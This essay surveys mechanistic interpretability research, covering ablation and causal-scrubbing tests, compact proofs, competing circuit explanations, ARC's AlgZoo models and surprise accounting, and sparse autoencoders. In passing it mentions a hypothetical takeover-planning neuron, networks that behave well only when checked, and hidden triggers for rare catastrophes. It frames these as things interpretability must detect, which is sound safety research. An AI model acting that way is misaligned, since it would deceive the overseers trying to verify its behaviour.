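The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, which need to predict human text rather than every possible sequence. It also concerns only the length of a description, and a long description can still be easy to understand. A telephone directory, for example, has no short description but is easy to follow. If a model's complexity consists mostly of separate facts and rules of thumb, people could look these up as needed. The objection succeeds only where many parts depend on one another so heavily that none of them makes sense alone. Such interdependence rules out even a useful approximation of those parts, but it need not occur everywhere, and researchers could still explain the rest of the model.

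Recent work offers some evidence that individual neurons are simpler than they seemed. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) revisits the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour that both have. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these sides have one main function and that 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

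Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. Nanda thinks Cammarata is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, and doubts that readable neurons would add up to a complete picture anyway. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he imagines a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world, but only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Most of these pairs presumably do nothing interesting together, but researchers would still have to find the ones that do. This is the problem of hidden structure that the commenter raised, and it remains even if each neuron is legible.

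Some parts of a model may also be too rare or too faint to find. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's worry that a large fraction of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". It would be very hard to show that these parts have no simple description, because mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object. When researchers fail to explain part of a model, they usually can't tell whether no simple explanation exists or they just haven't thought of it. For example, Cammarata's suggestion that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V came six years after *Zoom In*.

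## How an explanation of a model can be tested

Researchers often can't tell whether something in a network has no simple explanation, or whether an explanation they have found is right. According to the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), most studies evaluate their results with ad-hoc methods, which makes it hard to measure progress or compare techniques. Without a shared measure, neither the ambitious programme's researchers nor its critics can show whether it is getting closer to its goal.

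The available tests range from the weakest, which only requires an explanation to list the parts of the network that matter, to the strictest, which requires it to predict the network's internal numbers or support a mathematical proof.

### Removing parts

Researchers can use ablation to test a proposed circuit in two ways. In a sufficiency test, they ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the model can still do the task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines a faithful circuit as one that passes this test. In a necessity test, they ablate the circuit itself and check whether the model can no longer do the task. The results can differ. For example, if either of two attention heads can supply the right name without the other, each head passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test.

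The whole network always passes a sufficiency test, so a circuit also has to be small. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six published circuits and found that two could lose 20 per cent of their connections with little effect.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for completing sentences with "Mary" shows how such tests work in practice. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured how far the right name's logit was ahead of the wrong name's:

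score = 100 × (lead with everything outside the circuit ablated) ÷ (lead in the full model)

If the right name leads by 4 points in the full model and by 3 points in the isolated circuit, the circuit scores 75 per cent. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87 per cent.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this number depends heavily on how one runs the test. They list six choices involved in running it, and the seven earlier studies they reviewed had all chosen differently. Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, so the heads inside the circuit could still exchange information along connections outside it. In a forum post with the same title, Miller and colleagues report that ablating the connections instead raised the score to nearly 150 per cent, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more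 strongly than the whole model did. Other choices lowered the score, sometimes below zero, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the model's. Suppose the right name leads by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another in the full model, and by 2 points on both in the circuit. Averaging the leads first gives a score of 80 per cent, while averaging the two prompts' own scores, 50 and 200 per cent, gives 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first. Scores on single prompts also varied widely, with some above 10,000 per cent, so a circuit can match the model well on average while matching it badly on most prompts.

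The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Besides zero or an average, researchers can use the activation from another prompt, which is called resampling. A resampled value, like an average over similar prompts, keeps whatever the prompts have in common, while zero removes it. Miller and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a tiny transformer whose workings they knew exactly, because it was compiled with Tracr. One of its connections carried only information about the positions of tokens, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserved that information, so the connection seemed unnecessary, but setting it to zero removed the information and made the connection seem essential. Neither result is wrong, because resampling tests whether the model needs the information that varies between prompts, while setting the connection to zero tests whether the model needs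 any of the information it carries.

Resampling can also add misleading information. Miller and colleagues tested a published circuit from a model that names the sport an athlete plays, and the circuit scored zero when they switched from average to resampled values. The resampled values came from prompts about athletes in other sports, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

Setting a part's activations to zero can give a false impression of what the part does. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting their activations to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost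 nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Yavuz therefore found no sign that the neurons contained anything about a particular city, although the model needed them and the first test alone suggests that they help to recall capitals.

A search for a small circuit can exploit these weaknesses. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post about circuits pruned from weight-sparse models, warns that someone who sets many parts of a model to zero or to their average values can get almost any result, by choosing important parts so that the effects of removing them cancel out.

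### Causal scrubbing

Ablation can show which parts matter, but not what they do. A researcher could pick out the right heads, describe every one of them wrongly, and still get a perfect score. In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a stricter test in *Causal Scrubbing*. Researchers first state what each part represents, then replace its activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the statement is true.

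For example, suppose a network receives three numbers and has to say whether at least one of the first two is above 3. Someone proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C does nothing useful. For the input (5, 6, 7), this hypothesis allows the following replacements:

| Part | Proposed role | Replacement may come from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Is the first number above 3? | Any input with a first number above 3, such as (8, 0, 4) |
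| B | Is the second number above 3? | Any input with a second number above 3, such as (1, 9, 2) |
| C | None | Any input |

Redwood makes all the permitted replacements at once, working backwards from the output, and repeats this for many randomly chosen inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. If someone had wrongly proposed that B does nothing, the network would often get (1, 9, 2) wrong, because B's activation could come from an input with a small second number.

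A false hypothesis can still pass. Suppose A really checks whether the first number is above 6. The network then gets (5, 0, 7) wrong, and a replacement from (8, 0, 4) corrects the mistake, but the reverse replacement makes the network get (8, 0, 4) wrong. If the three numbers are independent, such changes cancel out, so average performance stays the same even though the description of A is false.

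Redwood acknowledges that its test can't catch every error. The test can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also make an incomplete explanation look complete if the explanation leaves out negative heads. When these heads suppress a rule of thumb that would have given the right answer, scrambling their output improves performance, which can hide the damage from other omissions. The researchers suggest letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis in whatever way changes its score most, which would expose important omissions.

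They tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. On their scale, 100 per cent is the original model's performance and 0 per cent is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. They proposed that the model relies mostly on three attention heads. In their hypothesis, two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Adding details about how the first two heads work gave a score of 88 per cent, and adding details about the third instead gave 84 per cent. With both sets of details, the score fell to 72 per cent. More detailed hypotheses permit more replacements, so mistakes have more chances to show up.

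Induction heads are usually described as copying whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Surprisingly, a hypothesis based on this description recovered only 35 per cent of performance in a two-layer model, on text where these heads are often useful. The researchers raised this to 86 per cent with a revised hypothesis that let the heads match three tokens in a row and use more information from the first layer, and that treated three of the earlier heads separately. One of the field's best-known mechanisms was therefore more complicated than most descriptions of it.

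It isn't clear how good 86 per cent is. One of the researchers wrote a few months later that they were confused about what such scores meant. They would have taken a score of 95 per cent as a sign that an explanation was basically correct, but a lower one might mean either that the explanation missed some minor factors or that it was useless for safety. A commenter worried that the test is too strict for a real circuit to pass. The test also takes a lot of computation, because it treats each path from input to output separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues say this often makes the full procedure impractical.

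### Simulating activations

In causal scrubbing, the replacement activations come from the network itself, so an explanation has to specify which inputs are alike but not what number a part will output. A simulation test is stricter in this respect, because the numbers have to come from the explanation. Someone who has only a written description of a neuron, such as "responds to mentions of Paris", predicts how strongly it will activate on each token. Researchers then replace the real activations with the predictions and measure how much worse the model performs. Gao suggested this kind of benchmark.

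Running the model is important because a description's predictions can score well and still miss activations that matter. If a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 3, and the description predicts 0, 8, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.93. But the 3 it missed may come from a second use of the neuron, and later layers may depend on it. Researchers had a similar problem when they interpreted SoLU models from their strongest activations.

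Redwood did something close to this for one attention head in its parentheses model. The researchers proposed that the important part of the head's output followed a simple formula based on the proportion of opening parentheses. They kept the formula's value and replaced the remainder of the output with the remainder from other inputs. In a simulation of a whole model, errors in the early layers would change what every later layer receives, so descriptions that work well one at a time might fail together.

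### Turning an explanation into a proof

The tests so far check only the inputs that researchers choose to run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove that a network's accuracy over all possible inputs can't fall below a certain level. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could also check every one, and they found that the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

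The networks all worked in roughly the same way. The head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copied whatever it attended to. Given 10, 11, 12 and 13, it would give 13 about 71 per cent of its attention and 12 about 21 per cent. Even three copies of 12 would together get only 87 per cent as much attention as a single 13, so the largest number would still contribute most to the output.

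To turn this account into a proof, the researchers designed a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a minimum accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. They had to assume that anything the account left unexplained lowered accuracy as much as possible. In effect, such a proof is an ablation test with the worst possible replacement values.

Some understanding of the network made the proof much shorter. The researchers showed that if a network of this kind gets certain simpler inputs right, it must also get the more complicated ones right. To cover the input (3, 9, 20, 5), for example, they needed to check only inputs made from the largest number (20), the last number (5) and one of the others (3 or 9). The same simple inputs cover many other cases. They called this proof cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. Even shorter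 proofs used more of the explanation.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best shorter proof | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking every input gives the best result but requires no understanding, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof of the same accuracy, or a proof of higher accuracy with the same amount of calculation. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this. Several of their proofs replaced the table of attention scores with a single simple pattern. Among proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks that fitted the pattern better.

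Such proofs often have to assume a worst case that can never happen, and the refinement in the last row of the table reduces this problem. Suppose two parts of a network add 10 and −8 to the right answer's lead when the last number is even, and −8 and 10 when it is odd. The total is always 2, but a proof that considers the parts separately has to assume −8 for each, or −16 in total. The researchers moved the average of one part's contribution into the other part before taking the worst case.

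The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, and their product is very close to a simple pattern. When the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, a good explanation of a large network might not lead to a useful proof, and failing this test would be only weak evidence against the explanation.

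In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC hopes to replace them with mechanistic estimates, which can be wrong, and to judge those estimates by a method called surprise accounting.

### Many explanations for one network

Researchers usually talk about finding *the* mechanism behind a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the standard tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

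They found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit also had many possible interpretations, about 536 on average, or more than 45,000 altogether. One reason is that a neuron outputs a range of numbers, and someone has to decide which of them count as yes. The same made-up neuron can then seem to compute two different things:

| Inputs | Activation | Yes if above 0.2 | Yes if above 0.8 |
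|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 0 | No | No |
| No, yes | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| Yes, no | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Yes, yes | 1 | Yes | Yes |

With the lower threshold, the neuron says whether at least one input is yes. With the higher one, it says whether both are.

Méloux and colleagues also tried starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its steps. They tested each match by swapping in activations from other inputs, much as in causal scrubbing. Two different algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 such matches in total. Larger networks generally had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

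XOR is so simple that a network computing it provides little evidence for choosing between explanations. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, although the number no longer clearly fell beyond four functions. This is mildly encouraging for ambitious interpretability, because an explanation of a whole model has to account for many behaviours with the same parts. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to cover all of a network's internal states and justify leaving anything out. But they doubt that simplicity alone would be enough to choose between explanations.

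Larger models have similar problems. In GPT-2 small, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found many different circuits for the "Mary" task by changing the search settings. Yavuz studied two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the film's main character usually made the models prefer Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in cases where copying the full group changed the preferred answer. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each also change it in 3 of 10 cases in one small model, 7 of 10 in a second and 7 of 8 in a third.

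A model may have two ways of reaching the same answer, and a full explanation would then include both, so these subsets aren't necessarily competing explanations. The XOR results are more troubling because the interpretations contradict one another. Pragmatists can accept several explanations as long as each helps to predict or control the model, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. But being useful in this way isn't enough to support Olah's claim about every possible situation, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree about an untested one.

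*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) tries to define what would make one explanation the right one. It distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps also match the model's. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Each would be a behaviourally faithful explanation of the other, but not an explanatorily faithful one, because their steps differ.

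Their definition assumes that a network contains a structure for researchers to discover. It is a reasonable account of the ambitious programme's goal, and it explains why reproducing outputs isn't enough. In practice, though, researchers still have to compare steps by intervening on activations, and Méloux and colleagues found that incompatible algorithms could pass such a comparison perfectly.

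### What whole-model explanations have passed

So far, the best results for explanations of whole networks come from toy models. Researchers can prove about 70 per cent accuracy for the largest-number transformers when they use most of the explanation, and 95 per cent when they use less of it and calculate more. A commenter on Redwood Research's post applied a version of causal scrubbing to an explanation of a small network that does remainder arithmetic, and reported that the explanation held up quite well. Redwood's own explanation of the parentheses checker did less well, at 72 per cent.

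Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that he didn't think anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Even Gao, who is far more hopeful about the programme, knows of no method that passes his strictest tests. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing its results, and Shlegeris now thinks researchers should judge methods by their performance on practical tasks. Few others adopted causal scrubbing, partly, Shlegeris suspects, because it is a nuisance to implement and makes people's explanations look bad.

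## What has been fully explained in very small models

The most complete explanations so far are of networks trained on a single mathematical task. Some of these networks are small enough for researchers to inspect every weight, which makes them the easiest to understand completely.

### Modular addition

For several years the standard example was modular addition, in which you add two numbers, divide by a fixed number and keep the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Nanda and colleagues explained in 2023 how a small transformer does this arithmetic.

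On a clock face, each hour is worth 30 degrees. The number 10 becomes 300 degrees and 3 becomes 90 degrees. Together they make 390 degrees, which points the same way as 30 degrees, and so the answer is 1. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them using identities taught at school, such as:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the clock face score 0.87, which is too close to 1 to distinguish them reliably. The network therefore repeats the calculation with clock hands that move at different speeds. If a second hand moves 150 degrees per hour, the neighbours are 150 degrees away from the right answer and score −0.87. When the scores from both hands are added, the right answer has a total of 2 and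 every other answer has at most 1.

Zhong and colleagues then found that only some networks trained on this task use this method, which they called the Clock. Others learned a less intuitive method called the Pizza, or something more complex, according to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics. A Pizza network uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3, this midpoint lies in the direction of 15 degrees. The midpoint of 0 and 1 lies in the same direction, and that of 6 and 7 in the opposite direction. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 o'clock are on this same line through the centre. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre itself, so the network has to rely on other speeds for those pairs.

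An accurate account of one network can therefore be wrong about another that learned the same task, even if, as later researchers argued, the two share some geometry. This isn't limited to modular addition. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared thousands of networks on memory and decision-making tasks and found that networks with equal performance could work very differently inside.

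### Explanations that predict

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC thinks researchers in ambitious interpretability have put too much effort into "partially understanding incredibly complex models" and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It suspects one reason is confusion about what full understanding means, and proposes a definition.

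For ARC, explaining a trained model means giving a mechanistic estimate of its performance, one deduced from its weights. Researchers usually estimate performance by sampling instead, running the model on random inputs and counting its mistakes. If a model is right 95.3 per cent of the time, an estimate from 10,000 inputs will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many inputs.

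Estimating a network's average output by sampling requires the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones, which a mechanistic estimate is not allowed to use. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme example, in which a rough analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method has to count those hundred inputs as 1 and keep using an average of 0 for the rest, unless the network's structure provides a reason to change it. This rule seems unreasonable for an ordinary network, but it makes more sense for one that might behave well only when somebody is checking.

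Mechanistic estimates can be very crude. If a model chooses between ten options, one could estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent without looking at it. ARC therefore compares an estimate's error with the amount of computation it took, and asks whether sampling would have done better with the same amount. It conjectures that a mechanistic method can always at least match sampling if it is given a suitable description of the network's structure. To rule out descriptions that simply state the answer, ARC requires the same description to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, suggests that this conjecture might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. It can't quite do so yet, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

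ARC judges whether a model is fully understood using surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of the model's performance still looks like a coincidence. A result with a one-in-two chance counts as 1 bit of surprise, and a result with a one-in-1,024 chance counts as 10.

total surprise = bits spent on checks in the explanation + bits left unexplained

ARC compares this total with the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would perform as well, training did 40 bits of selection. An explanation is full when its total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of selection, because training then accounts for all the remaining coincidences.

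Surprise accounting rules out explaining a model by checking every case. Confirming one by one that a model answered a million yes-or-no questions correctly would add up to a million bits of surprise. The 432 weights of one AlgZoo model, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up fewer than 14,000 bits, and training can't have done more selection than that. The method therefore favours short explanations, as compact proofs do, but it also accepts arguments that fall short of proof.

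### Ten parameters

ARC has spent the most time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step to update a few internal values. The smallest has two neurons, a and b, which both start at 0. It reads only two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one.

ARC found weights by hand that do this task perfectly. When the network reads a number x, it updates both neurons at once:

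new a = ReLU(−a + b + x)

new b = ReLU(a − b − x)

After the last number, the model gives position 0 (the first number) a score of a − b and position 1 (the second number) a score of b − a, and picks the position with the higher score.

| Inputs | a, b after the first number | a, b after the second | Scores for positions 0 and 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 | Position 1 |
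| 1, 3 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | Position 0 |
| −2, −5 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 | −3, 3 | Position 1 |

This works for all inputs because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) always equals z. Each step therefore replaces a − b with the new number minus the old a − b. After two steps, a − b is the second number minus the first, which is positive exactly when the first is smaller.

The trained network is similar. Once ARC had rescaled its neurons in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged, all ten weights had the same signs as in the hand-built version. Their sizes are slightly off, however. The score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 is

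p × (first number) − q × (second number)

where p and q are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. In four regions, p and q can be unequal without causing a mistake, provided the right one is larger. The other two regions contain the cases where the inputs are almost equal, and there p and q have to match. Training made them match to about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only if the two numbers are within about 0.05 per cent of each other. For the random inputs ARC uses, this gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC needed only a handful of calculations to work this out, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

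| Step | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Checking the signs of ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Checking whether p or q is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Checking that p and q nearly match in two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Accuracy left unexplained | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make p and q nearly equal, and it is "relatively comfortable" in claiming a full understanding. ARC did not measure this match, but its argument is convincing for such a small network. Whether a larger network counts as fully understood could depend on how many bits of selection one thinks training did.

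### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC had examined the smallest network region by region, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next network takes three numbers as input, has four neurons and 32 parameters, and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, where parts of the network nearly mirror each other, so one check can cover several cases. It roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the smallest one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

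The network that defeated ARC reads ten numbers with 16 neurons. It has 432 parameters and is right 95.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 10 per cent. ARC couldn't examine it region by region, so it looked for features instead. It found two neurons, here called A and B, that keep track of the largest number so far:

new A ≈ ReLU(A + B)

new B ≈ ReLU(x − A − B)

A holds the previous record, and B holds the amount by which the newest number beats it.

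| Number read | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Three more neurons build on these. One holds the gap between the largest number so far and the newest. The other two hold the same gap but ignore one recent number. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. In the list 2, 7, 4, the maximum is still 7 without the 2, but it drops to 4 without the 7. ARC built a network by hand that calculates the maximum without each of the ten numbers in turn, and it was right 99 per cent of the time.

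ARC got little further with the trained network. The five neurons it could describe receive almost no input from most of the others, so it could study them nearly in isolation, but most of the remaining 11 are densely connected. It couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its hand-built 22-neuron network. Its descriptions are also approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons. As a result, ARC couldn't use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well.

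A hand-built solution shows how a network could do a task, but the trained network may do it differently. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes a similar problem with another small transformer. The solvers worked out how the transformer labelled its inputs, but argued that it had never learned the rule its creator had used to label the training data.

### An open challenge

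ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. A method could get one network right by luck, so it has to work on average across many copies with noise added to their weights. ARC would consider such a method a major breakthrough, and expects full understanding to be even harder.

Several readers tried, and one commenter on ARC's post found that the signals in four neurons depend almost entirely on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. A simple formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in these signals, though only about 95 per cent for some subsets. But the commenter had fitted the formula to the network's activations, and only partly understood how the weights produce it.

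Keane, another reader, set every number in the list to zero except the largest two, and the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Its mistakes therefore seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers. He also found that almost any ablation badly damages the network, so it has little redundancy. In his account, the network's internal state moves along a spiral as it reads the list, and its position on the spiral encodes where the two largest numbers were. A smaller correction encodes which of the two was larger.

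Someone asked Keane whether he could turn this into a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He replied that he was getting close. If one knows which neurons are active at each step, one can ignore the ReLUs and combine the steps into a single linear calculation. But the calculation he published takes only two numbers as input, so it leaves out the interference that lowers the accuracy from 100 to 95.3 per cent. Keane wasn't sure he had done what ARC asked for.

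None of the posts listed on ARC's website in late September 2026 reports a solution. ARC is now developing methods for untrained networks, whose weights are random, and hopes to adapt these methods to each step of training.

These methods work by following the whole distribution of inputs through the network. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. This takes one line to calculate, but estimating it to within 1 per cent by sampling would take about 21,000 samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended the idea to whole networks. Their method tracks the average activations at each layer, how these vary together, and some of the ways they depart from a bell curve. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it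 beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

This is the clearest evidence that ARC's conjecture can hold for networks too large to examine region by region. But the networks contained no learned algorithm, and a learned algorithm made the 432-parameter network so difficult. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. In 2026 ARC announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimates for random networks with eight hidden layers. AIcrowd, which organises the contest with ARC, describes the same task for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

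### What follows for large models

ARC calls full understanding of its models "practically a prerequisite" for ambitious work on large language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. A full explanation of a language model would have to include how it finds the second-largest number in a list, but not how ARC's recurrent network does, and the two methods may differ. The Clock and the Pizza show that two networks can do the same sum in different ways. The case for a prerequisite therefore rests on difficulty, since researchers who can't explain a network with 432 parameters seem unlikely to explain one with billions.

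But how hard a network is to understand may not depend only on its size. The 432-parameter network has to compare ten numbers with 16 neurons, while ARC's tidier solution needed 22. Training may have produced a tangled solution because 16 neurons were too few for a neater one, and a larger network might have room to keep its calculations separate. The neurons ARC understood were the ones with few strong connections, which fits this explanation. However, language models also have more to represent as they grow, and if they rely heavily on superposition, they may have just as little room.

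ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder to analyse than MLPs, because they reuse the same weights at every step and interesting structure can build up. AlgZoo also includes transformers, but ARC has spent far less time on them. Its failure with one recurrent network therefore doesn't show that a transformer with a few hundred parameters would be equally hard to analyse.

One could also object that ARC's standard is stricter than safety work needs. A developer can find out that a network is right 95.3 per cent of the time by running it, without deducing the figure from the weights. The developer might be satisfied with knowing which neurons track the largest number and how the network behaves without them, and ARC and its readers already know a good deal about this.

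Counting failures is enough for many practical purposes, but it can easily miss rare ones. To estimate their risk from the weights, researchers would have to account for small effects and seemingly unimportant neurons, which the analysis of the 432-parameter network failed to do. The objection is therefore more useful to pragmatists than to anyone who wants an explanation complete enough to support Olah's safety claim.

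### Understanding without people

Although ARC presents AlgZoo as a test for ambitious interpretability, its own plan doesn't require people to understand networks. It expects most networks to contain structures far too complicated for that. In ARC's plan, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and an algorithm would use it to estimate, for example, how often the network will do something catastrophic. ARC calls this "full, algorithmic understanding" and contrasts it with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers want. It thinks of its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

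ARC illustrates the benefit with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions are all met. Suppose each is met on one input in a million, and we know from the model's structure that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million. But if one hidden trigger could set off all three conditions, the risk might be as high as one in a million, so the explanation has to capture any such link.

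ARC also doubts that the finished weights will always be enough to explain a model. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs already show. In the worst case, a model's weights could be scrambled in the same way, and studying them would not help. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It hopes this would take no more computation than the training itself.

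ARC does not yet have a general method for describing the structure that training creates, or for using such a description. One of its researchers, writing for himself in 2026, wrote that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win, and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

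## Whether ordinary networks break down into simple parts

ARC made the least progress on the densely connected neurons of its 432-parameter network. Ordinary language models are dense throughout, so the ambitious programme needs a way to rewrite them as parts that people can study more or less separately. Since 2023 researchers have tried this mainly by breaking down a model's activations, and more recently by breaking down its weights. People can often name the resulting parts, but it is less clear whether the network contained them all along or the method created them.

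### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector x at each token. The autoencoder processes each vector in two steps:

strengths = σ(W₁(x − b) + c)

reconstruction = W₂ × strengths + b

Each column of W₂ is one direction in the dictionary, and there are far more directions than x has dimensions. The first step gives every direction a strength, and the function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. The second step adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts the two tables and the offsets b and c to reduce

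loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × (number of directions in use)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises descriptions that use many directions at once. A larger λ gives sparser but less accurate descriptions. In another common version, σ keeps only the k largest strengths, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

The three arrows from the earlier example of superposition show why sparsity matters. They add up to zero, so an activation equal to A is also equal to 2A + B + C. Both descriptions reconstruct it perfectly, but the first uses one direction and the second uses three, so the first has the lower loss. The method therefore assumes that the sparsest description is closest to what the model represents. This is plausible if most features are rare, but the training doesn't test this assumption.

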